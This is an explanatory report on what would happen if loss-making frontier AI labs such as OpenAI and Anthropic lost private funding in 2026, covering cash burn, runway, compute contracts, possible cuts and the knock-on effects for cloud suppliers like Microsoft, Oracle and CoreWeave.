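# What happens to a loss-making frontier AI lab if private funding dries up

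## What does it mean for a lab's funding to dry up?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training and running these models takes a lot of computing power, and some labs spend far more on it than they earn from customers. Investors and lenders cover the difference. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than its business brings in (Dina, *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports*, 2026). Such a company has to keep finding backers. If it can't, it may cut spending sharply, borrow on harsh terms, sell itself, go through bankruptcy or seek government support, and each would affect its models, staff and safety work differently.

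None of the largest frontier labs has failed yet, so the evidence comes from their current finances and contracts, insolvency law and the histories of smaller companies, and much beyond that is inference.

### Where the money comes from

A lab's own income comes from customers. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, charges businesses to use its models and, since February 2026, has shown advertisements in the chatbot. Most of its sales are now to businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

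Share sales bring in the largest sums. A buyer of new shares gets part of the company but no promise of repayment. The lab and the buyer must first agree on what the whole company is worth. In a down round, the lab sells shares at a lower valuation than last time, which reduces the paper value of shares bought at the earlier price. In a private round, the lab sells to investors it has approached itself, such as venture capital firms, state-backed funds and other companies. The alternative is an initial public offering (IPO), in which the lab lists its shares on a stock exchange, where almost anyone can buy them, and has to publish its accounts.

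The lab must repay loans with interest however the business is doing, and lenders like to see steady income or assets they could seize. OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). The company plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

Labs also raise money from their suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale and rent out computing power, and Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. All three invested in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced that seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26.0 billion of its shares that November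 (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers have a motive to invest that ordinary funds lack, because the lab may spend some of the money on their products. But if demand for chips and computing falls, suppliers have less to invest when labs need it most.

### Losses, cash burn and runway

News reports give both operating losses and cash burn for these companies, and the two figures can differ widely. An operating loss is the amount by which a company's running costs exceed its revenue under accounting rules, which assign each cost and sale to a particular period. Cash burn is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what its business brings in. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss but uses no cash. When a customer pays for a year in advance, the company receives all the cash at once but records the revenue month by month. A deposit on chips uses cash immediately, but the company records the cost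 over the years it runs the chips.

Whether a lab is losing money, and how much, depends on the measure used. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (2026). Dina puts the loss at about $13.5 billion with stock-based pay included. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter but took in $2.6 billion more cash than it paid out. The cash figure comes from 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews that draws on reporting by the technology news service The Information.

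A lab fails when it runs out of cash to pay its bills. It can report losses for years before that happens, and even a profitable lab can fail if its bills fall due before its customers pay. Runway, the usual measure of how long a lab's cash will last, is the cash in hand divided by the rate of cash burn. OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to DoNews, and it expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, $100 billion would last two and a half years.

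A lab's runway is hard to estimate because its burn rate changes. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. By December the forecast was $45 billion, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion of that in the first quarter, so the forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three. At that pace, $100 billion would last less than two years.

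### Three ways for the money to stop

What a lab can do about a shrinking runway depends on who else still has money. That makes it worth separating three cases.

In the mildest case, investors lose confidence in one lab because of its growth, spending or accounts, but keep funding its rivals. The lab may only have to accept a lower valuation to raise money. If that isn't enough, there are still healthy companies that could lend to it, buy it or hire its people.

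A closed private market is a different problem. Funds stop buying into any lab's private rounds, perhaps because they can't sell what they already own, but new companies can still list on stock exchanges. A lab may then list its shares and raise more than it ever could privately, unless its published accounts would put investors off, in which case it has neither source of money. Listing can also take months. OpenAI filed confidentially with the US securities regulator in June 2026 and had still not listed in December, so a lab that starts only when its cash is running low has probably started too late.

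In the worst case, private investors, stock market investors and lenders all turn away from AI at the same time. Rival labs would also be short of cash. Suppliers' shares would have fallen, and the companies best able to rescue a lab would have reason to conserve their money. Developers owned by a profitable company, as Google's is, could keep operating on the parent's other income for as long as its management and shareholders tolerated it.

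One of these cases can lead to another, because bad news about one lab can make it more expensive for the others to raise money. On 4 December 2026, a report that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing contributed to a general fall in AI shares. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% that day and Nvidia fell 8%, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026), though Nvidia's shares were also hurt by its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee.

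### OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI is a current example of a lab that has trouble raising money while a rival does not. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors balked at the price, and in late October OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money (The Next Web, *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn*, 2026). About a week later it cut the amount it was seeking to around $20 billion, after several investors had trimmed their commitments during a fall in AI shares (The Next Web, *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports*, 2026).

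Investors wired OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November. At the start of December the company was still looking for the other $9 billion and had given investors more time to decide. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. OpenAI could also raise money by going public, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and the company has moved its listing to 2027.

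Investors are valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more than in March, so none of this is a down round. But two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves soon.

Some of the difficulty affects the whole sector. By the end of October the Nasdaq index had fallen 7.8% from its record, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had lost 12% in a single day. Yet Anthropic carried out the largest IPO in history during this slump. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its size at $81 billion, which covers the 980 million shares first offered at $83 each. The banks' option to buy additional shares took the offering to $93.5 billion, and the sale to suppliers brought the total to $119.5 billion, which is why other reports give a figure of more than $100 billion.

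Investors had plenty of money for frontier AI in November 2026, but most of it went to Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and it is less clear why. They may have judged OpenAI the worse bet. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's opaque accounts and the speed of its spending. But the two labs also draw on similar investors, and OpenAI had hoped to finish its round before Anthropic listed. Some funds may have already spent what they had available for AI. If that was the main reason, OpenAI could find it easier to raise money after Anthropic's listing, but if investors mainly distrusted OpenAI, it will need better financial results.

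OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own plan. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and companies have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it. OpenAI adds a projection of a year's usage to its income from active subscriptions, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), though the company declined to explain its method to Fortune. Multiplying its actual third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion. In October, OpenAI reported a figure about $20 billion lower than the one investors had heard a month before, which helps explain why they want fuller accounts. Comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are also rough, because Anthropic counts everything sold through its cloud partners, while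 OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at November's $50 billion, it will take in about $12.5 billion a quarter. That is 25% more than it took in from July to September, and close to the nearly $13 billion it expects for the last quarter of the year. The forecast for 2027 looks more at risk. OpenAI has told investors that revenue will triple that year to about $105 billion, which would require an average pace more than double November's.

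In response to the doubts, OpenAI told Fortune that it has only begun to tap the technology's economic potential, Forlini reports. It pointed to advertising that is "scaling rapidly", new cybersecurity products, and business sales, where annualised revenue doubled in the third quarter. Its adjusted loss also fell from $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. The growth in business sales and the narrower margin count in its favour, although both date from before sales went flat. Advertising is still a small part of the business. In August it was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about a fiftieth of the total.

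This is a difficult fundraising, not insolvency. An insolvent company can't pay its debts when they fall due, or owes more than it owns, and nothing in OpenAI's reported figures suggests either. It had more than $100 billion in cash in September and has taken in $11 billion since. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune in December that it had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", a phrase that may cover more than cash. The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027, so going without it would do little direct harm.

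OpenAI can get through an autumn of poor fundraising, but its plans depend on raising much more money before the end of the decade. A July presentation put its total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, according to Dina. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than even the larger figure for what it has in hand. Much of the spending goes on compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts to pay for computing capacity. In July, The Information put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion.

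Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in the New York Times in January 2026 that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months, by the middle of 2027. *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*, in Tom's Hardware, summarizes his reasons. Chatbot users are hard to charge because most use free versions and will switch to another when theirs introduces advertisements or usage limits. Older companies such as Microsoft and Meta can wait for AI to become profitable because they have other profitable businesses, and OpenAI has none.

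OpenAI has burned cash even faster than the projections of the time, which had its burn reaching $40 billion only in 2028. Mallaby has so far been wrong about investors. They put in $122 billion in March, two months after his column, and another $11 billion in November, and on present figures OpenAI will still have tens of billions of dollars when his deadline arrives. But the March round alone was about as large as the entire cash reserve OpenAI reported six months later. Without that round or deep cuts, the company might have run out of money before the end of 2026.

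## What can a lab cut, and how much time does that buy?

A lab that can't raise enough money has to spend less, and its biggest expense is computing. It can stop training a model in a day, but if it has rented the computers for several years, it may have to keep paying for them. How much longer its money lasts after a cut depends on its contracts as well as on what it switches off.

Anthropic's contracts are the best available guide to what a lab in trouble could get out of, because outsiders know more about them than about any other lab's. Anthropic isn't short of money, but it had to describe its obligations in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its IPO and amended in November. OpenAI has published nothing similar.

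### The quickest savings and the slowest

A lab can most easily cut spending it hasn't committed to yet. It can stop signing contracts, freeze hiring and cancel marketing within days. Dropping a side project is nearly as quick, but it saves little cash if the project mainly used computers and staff the lab still has to pay for.

Free users cost a lab money whenever they use a model. The lab can reduce that cost overnight by lowering their usage limits or moving them to a smaller model. But if these changes drive users away, the lab gives up some future income, because some of those people would later have subscribed and it could have shown advertisements to the others. In late 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI could add $194 billion in revenue by raising the share of its users who pay from 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*).

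The cost of serving paying customers is harder to cut, because it falls mostly when they use the product less, which also reduces revenue.

A lab can dismiss staff within weeks, although it may first have to pay for notice periods and severance. It saves less cash than its reported staff costs, because it pays staff partly in shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay was roughly $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Teams that won't bring in revenue soon, including safety researchers, are the obvious ones to cut.

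Research and training offer the largest savings. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. If the larger figure includes the smaller, about $6.5 billion went on everything else, presumably in large part on developing new models. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the filing's total for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs.)

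A lab saves money by idling research computers only if its rental contracts let it stop paying for them. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion in third-quarter computing costs came under short-term commitments. A lab can let these expire within months. Anthropic told investors that such capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so a lab pays extra for the flexibility. It may have to keep paying the rest of its computing costs for years.

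### How compute commitments work

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, running as far as 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft that put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The later figure covers more kinds of obligation and a longer period, so the difference isn't all new spending.

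If Anthropic stopped using computing capacity tomorrow, the amount it owed would differ from all of these totals, because some contracts set a minimum payment, some can be ended early, and others depend on a supplier completing construction.

Anthropic's strictest contracts are with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It must spend a minimum with each "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If it spends less with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. The three minimums totaled $276.2 billion at the start of November, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Eight days later, Anthropic had promised more to Microsoft and Google, which brought the total to about $281 billion.

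Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity. If a data centre opens six months late, the bill for it comes later too. Such a delay helps a lab that is short of cash, but the lab can't control it.

Zinner reports that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop Microsoft capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Running out of money therefore doesn't entitle Anthropic to end them. A bankruptcy court could release a lab from contracts like these, but before bankruptcy the lab would have to persuade its suppliers to accept less.

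The agreements with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, are much easier to end. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. But either company can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May. This right to leave is by far the most useful term in the contracts for a lab making emergency cuts, but it is also dangerous, because SpaceXAI could use it to drop a weak customer that competes with it. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other computers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A lab that had stopped training might not need to replace all the computers it gave up.

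Other commitments depend on the supplier. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on 2 November, about $213.8 billion came from arrangements that Anthropic already had the right to terminate or that depended on conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise finance, find a site or get permits. In a general funding drought, some suppliers could fail to borrow the money for their data centres, and the lab's obligation to rent them would disappear. Anthropic lists such failures among its risks, since a growing lab needs the capacity, but a lab running out of cash might welcome them.

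But most of this relief would come too late. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in total over that year, so it could not avoid about 94% of its near-term bill this way.

A lab may also choose not to cancel a contract when it has the right to. The cloud company Lambda missed a deadline for building a data centre, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel a $34.9 billion server lease. Anthropic said it had no plans to do so, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026). A lab that still expects to grow would rather have the servers late than not at all, but one close to running out of money would probably cancel.

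### Paying later, or renting the computers to someone else

If a lab can't cancel a contract, it may be able to postpone the payments. Anthropic arranged this in advance with the chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. For notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13%, and the debt would grow to about $1.9 billion over the same time. Postponing payments can keep a lab operating through a year or two of poor fundraising, but it leaves the next investor with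 a larger debt.

Renting out spare capacity would bring in money straight away. SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, already rents chips to a competitor. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned $5.028 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

A struggling lab would find it harder than SpaceX to rent out its computers. SpaceX owns its chips, while a lab that leases its computers may need the supplier's permission to sublet them. Demand would also be weaker if the whole industry was cutting back. At the start of December 2026, The Information reported signs of a weaker market, including unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips.

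A lab like Anthropic also wouldn't have much hardware to sell. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it could still be paying for electricity supply long after it returned the chips.

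### What OpenAI has promised

Several very large figures for OpenAI's computing are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| When | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Altman's plan for computing over eight years |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Target for computing by 2030, given to investors |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | Projected spending on computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
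| December 2026 | $750 billion | Commitments for computing capacity through 2030 |

The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the figure includes "infrastructure", which the February target may not have included, so part of the increase could be due to a change of definition. The $750 billion figure appears in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

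The December figure, like the $665 billion that The Information reported in July, describes commitments. The others are plans, which OpenAI could abandon without owing anyone money. If the $750 billion and the $856 billion cover the same kinds of spending, OpenAI has committed to almost 90% of what it expects to spend by 2030, leaving little that it could cut just by changing its plans. But the terms of OpenAI's contracts are private, and some of the $750 billion in commitments may be as easy to leave as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI.

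Investors who look only at cash burn can miss how much a lab has promised to pay. Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its projected computing bill was far above February's target. Stan attributes this to OpenAI's partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI then pays them over time out of revenue, which it expects to reach $350 billion in 2030, about ten times its forecast for 2026.

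### A worked example of runway

The lab in this example is invented, with round numbers.

Suppose a lab has $40 billion in cash, revenue of $50 billion a year and costs of $90 billion a year. It burns $40 billion a year, so its cash will last 12 months. It then stops using $25 billion a year of training compute, but its contracts require it to keep paying for $15 billion of that, so it saves only $10 billion a year. It cuts another $8 billion a year from staff, marketing and side projects. Later, because it has no new model to offer, it loses $10 billion a year in revenue, and its serving costs fall by $6 billion a year.

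| | Revenue per year | Costs per year | Cash burn per year | Runway from $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | $50bn | $90bn | $40bn | 12 months |
| After the cuts | $50bn | $72bn | $22bn | about 22 months |
| After customers leave | $40bn | $66bn | $26bn | about 18 months |

The cuts buy ten extra months, and losing customers takes back about three and a half of them. (The last row assumes that the customers leave as soon as the lab makes the cuts. If they left gradually, the money would last a little longer.)

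Without the contracts, the lab would save the full $25 billion and burn only $7 billion a year after the cuts, so its cash would last well over five years. If it could rent out the idle computers for half of what it paid for them, it would burn $14.5 billion a year and its cash would last 33 months. If its serving computers were also under contract, so that it saved nothing when customers left, its cash would last only 15 months.

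Delaying cuts also reduces the time they buy. A lab that waited six months to make the same cuts would have $20 billion left when it made them. It would run out of money 17 months after the start instead of 22, even if it kept every customer.

Stopping training can even shorten the runway if enough customers leave as a result. In the example, stopping saves $10 billion a year. Each $10 billion of lost revenue costs the lab $4 billion, because it also saves $6 billion on serving, so revenue would have to fall by more than $25 billion to leave the lab worse off than if it had kept training. If serving cost only 15 cents per dollar of revenue, each $10 billion of lost revenue would cost the lab $8.5 billion, and a fall of just under $12 billion would wipe out the saving. A lab with a high margin has more income to cover its other costs when it stops training, but it loses more of that income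 with each customer who leaves.

### Could a lab stop training and live on its existing models?

Sam Altman used to advise start-up founders to stay close enough to profit that they could reach it before their next funding round if they had to. In *When good money goes bad*, a commentary by a business school professor, McDonald (2026) recalls this advice and asks whether OpenAI could do the same. McDonald compares OpenAI with Amazon, which went without profits for years but, in McDonald's view, could have made them if it had stopped putting growth first. Halting training would show whether a frontier lab's business could also make a profit.

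The best evidence in favour is the margin on serving models, which is the revenue left after the cost of running them for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn reports that revenue grew 1,300% in a year and serving costs grew 135%, which means that serving took almost 90 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2025.

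The true margin is probably lower than 85%, because Anthropic's revenue includes the share its cloud partners keep, and the company may record the cost of serving free users elsewhere. Still, the figures suggest that a successful lab can earn a lot from models it has already trained.

They also bear on whether a model earns back its development cost before a newer one replaces it. Anthropic doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so this test is rough. In the first half of 2026 it had about $13.9 billion left after serving costs, roughly twice the approximately $6.5 billion it spent on all other computing. It developed the models it was selling partly in 2025, when it spent much less. Counting only computing costs, those models seem to have paid for themselves within months.

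The same test gives the opposite result for a year earlier, when Anthropic had perhaps $0.1 billion left after serving customers and spent about $1.3 billion on its other computing. Both figures are estimates based on growth rates and Zinner's report that computing then cost about twice revenue. So whether a model earns back its cost seems to depend heavily on how fast sales grow after its release. The next model has to earn back more, because Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half.

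OpenAI is further from breaking even. It lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its costs, excluding stock-based pay, were about $20.9 billion against $10 billion of revenue. Even at November's higher sales rate of about $12.5 billion a quarter, it would have to cut costs by 40% to break even. Stopping all research might achieve that, but only if research accounts for at least 40% of its costs and OpenAI could stop paying for the computers used for it.

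### How long customers would stay

Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and that many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. It has obligations that run to 2045.

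Customers who are free to leave a lab may stay even when its models disappoint. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 47%, or $5.4 billion, a smaller increase than the $6.8 billion it added in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in those months.

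OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn. Radar Digital reports that people familiar with the business partly blamed the commercial performance of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI didn't launch that model until November, so it can't explain October's flat sales.

Revenue did not fall in either case. That is mildly encouraging for a lab thinking of stopping training, but both companies were still releasing models, so a disappointed customer could expect a better one soon. A lab that had announced the end of training would have no better model to promise. Labs' shares of customers can also shift considerably within months. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

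Cheaper models, as well as better ones, would put pressure on the lab. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open-source models were as good. This is one executive's strong opinion, but Anthropic also warns investors that it may have to lower its prices. A lab whose models no longer improve would compete more and more on price, and its margin would shrink even if it kept every customer.

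So a lab with Anthropic's margins could probably live on its existing models for some months, perhaps a year, if it could also shed the computing it no longer needed. Shedding that computing is the harder condition to meet. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of obligations that fall due in the year after September 2026. Without growth, those obligations would take all of its revenue before it paid its staff, even if it stopped training. Anthropic has ample cash to cover this and expects to grow. A lab with the same contracts but no cash reserve would gain little by stopping training unless its suppliers agreed to change the terms.

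A partial halt looks more practical. The lab could give up the largest training runs, keep improving its current models in cheaper ways and use the computers this frees up to serve customers. It would fall behind more slowly than under a full halt and have something to show a new investor or a buyer.

### What labs have cut so far

No lab of this size has yet made emergency cuts because it was running out of cash. Labs have taken milder measures, some of which may make later cuts harder.

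OpenAI's clearest retreat was the lower spending target it announced in February 2026. Altman's earlier plan of $1.4 trillion over eight years averaged $175 billion a year. The new target of about $600 billion by 2030 averages $120 billion a year if it covers the five years from 2026. The July presentation put spending over those years at $856 billion, or about $171 billion a year. Even allowing for differences in how the figures are defined, most of the reduction had been reversed by July. The cut was to planned spending, made while investors were still eager to fund OpenAI, and it was easy to reverse.

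OpenAI has tried harder to earn more from its existing users than to serve fewer of them. On 3 December, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, stressed the importance of making money from ChatGPT's large consumer audience, including people on the free version. Advertising brings in revenue from these users without charging them, but the advertising business would have to grow many times over to noticeably reduce OpenAI's cash burn.

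Raising prices would help sooner, but businesses are already looking at cheaper models. Anthropic has instead offered them lower rates if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It gives up some income now for revenue that would continue in a bad year, as its own suppliers have done in their contracts with it.

Anthropic is also trying to lower its computing costs by leasing chips in dedicated data centres, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It has committed to $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, over five-year leases, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company intends these chips to replace the expensive short-term capacity it rented in the third quarter. Each unit of computing should then cost less, but Anthropic will owe rent for five years, whereas it could have ended the short-term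 rentals within months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows what demand will be. He said it plans those orders around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning a level of growth it thinks it has about a 90% chance of beating. If Anthropic has kept to that rule and its forecasts are sound, it should be able to pay its bills in most bad years, but the rule offers much less protection in a year when customers and investors leave together.

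## Who else loses money if a lab cannot pay?

If a lab stops paying for its computers, the supplier still has to pay its own bills for those machines. How far the loss spreads depends on which companies in the chain of payments have enough other income to absorb it.

### One missed payment

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab rents chips from a cloud company for $100 million a month. Of that, the cloud company pays $25 million to the owner of the data centre it rents, $50 million to the lenders who financed its chips, and $10 million for electricity and staff. It keeps the remaining $15 million.

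If the lab doesn't pay, the cloud company has to find $85 million a month somewhere else. It may give the lab more time, or accept shares or promises to pay later. Ed Zitron, a writer and fierce critic of AI companies, expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon to treat OpenAI this way. He also says OpenAI can take 360 days to pay its bills. If so, outsiders might not notice a missed payment for most of a year.

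If the cloud company runs out of cash, it stops paying rent to the data centre's owner. The owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold particular assets and borrow against them. This vehicle may have no other income, and its parent company may have guaranteed little or none of its debt, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*. Without the rent, it can't pay its lenders or investors who hold bonds backed by the building.

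Lenders who financed the chips can seize and sell them, but selling many at once lowers their price. Some chip loans let the lender demand more collateral or early repayment when the chips lose value, so a second cloud company could get into trouble even if its own customers were still paying.

A cloud company can still lose money after it finds a new tenant. The company in the example needs $85 million a month to cover its bills, so it breaks even if the new tenant pays 15% less than the lab did. If the tenant pays 30% less, the company loses $15 million a month.

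### Microsoft and Oracle

If the cloud company is Microsoft, its landlords and lenders probably won't lose money, because Microsoft can pay them from its other businesses. Microsoft would still lose a very large customer.

Cloud companies publish the total value of sales they have contracted but not yet delivered. Microsoft's total rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last three months of 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, which puts OpenAI's part of the $625 billion at about $280 billion. StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* records OpenAI's share as 45%. By the end of September 2026, the total was $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

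Microsoft told investors that the total grew 84% in the year to June 2026, from $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Even if none of the earlier total came from OpenAI, 25% growth would bring the other customers to $460 billion, leaving at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. Microsoft also said that frontier labs contributed none of the growth in the June quarter, so OpenAI's share was probably no higher than about 41%.

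OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That equals OpenAI's revenue for the quarter and is 11% of Microsoft's. In the year to June, OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter, and made up around 70% of Microsoft's AI sales (Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*). Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is therefore growing quickly.

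Microsoft could survive the loss. In the September quarter it had an operating profit of about $46 billion and $18.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for buildings and equipment. If OpenAI's $10 billion had disappeared and Microsoft had saved nothing on costs, more than $8 billion of that cash would have remained. The longer-term risk is in its leases. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that hadn't started, mostly for data centres and some lasting 20 years. The owners of those buildings have a very reliable tenant. Microsoft's own customer contracts last 2.3 years on average, so it has to keep finding customers to fill the buildings.

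Oracle has a similar amount of contracted revenue and much less to fall back on. In September, Oracle (2026) put the total at $664 billion, without naming the customers. Oracle's annual report attributes a $500 billion increase to "certain significant cloud contracts", as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Oracle, Adding It Up*. One of these, with OpenAI, is worth about $300 billion, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. If OpenAI has used little of that contract so far, it makes up about 45% of Oracle's current total.

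Oracle is raising money from investors to build data centres for a customer that also depends on investors. Its free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and negative $5 billion in the next quarter, when it also sold $20 billion of new shares.

Some of Oracle's newer contracts limit its losses if a customer fails. Oracle said most of the growth in its contracted revenue between December 2025 and May 2026 came from large AI contracts in which the customer paid for the chips in advance or supplied them. If one of these customers fails, Oracle has an underused building but no chip loan to repay. But Oracle had already counted its $300 billion OpenAI contract in contracted revenue before December, so that contract may not include this protection.

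### Companies with less room for error

CoreWeave is closer to the cloud company in the example. It had $17.5 billion of long-term debt in March 2026, at an average interest rate of 11%, according to Compute Law Blog. That is about $1.9 billion of interest a year, or 23% of its annualized first-quarter revenue, and the company was already losing money.

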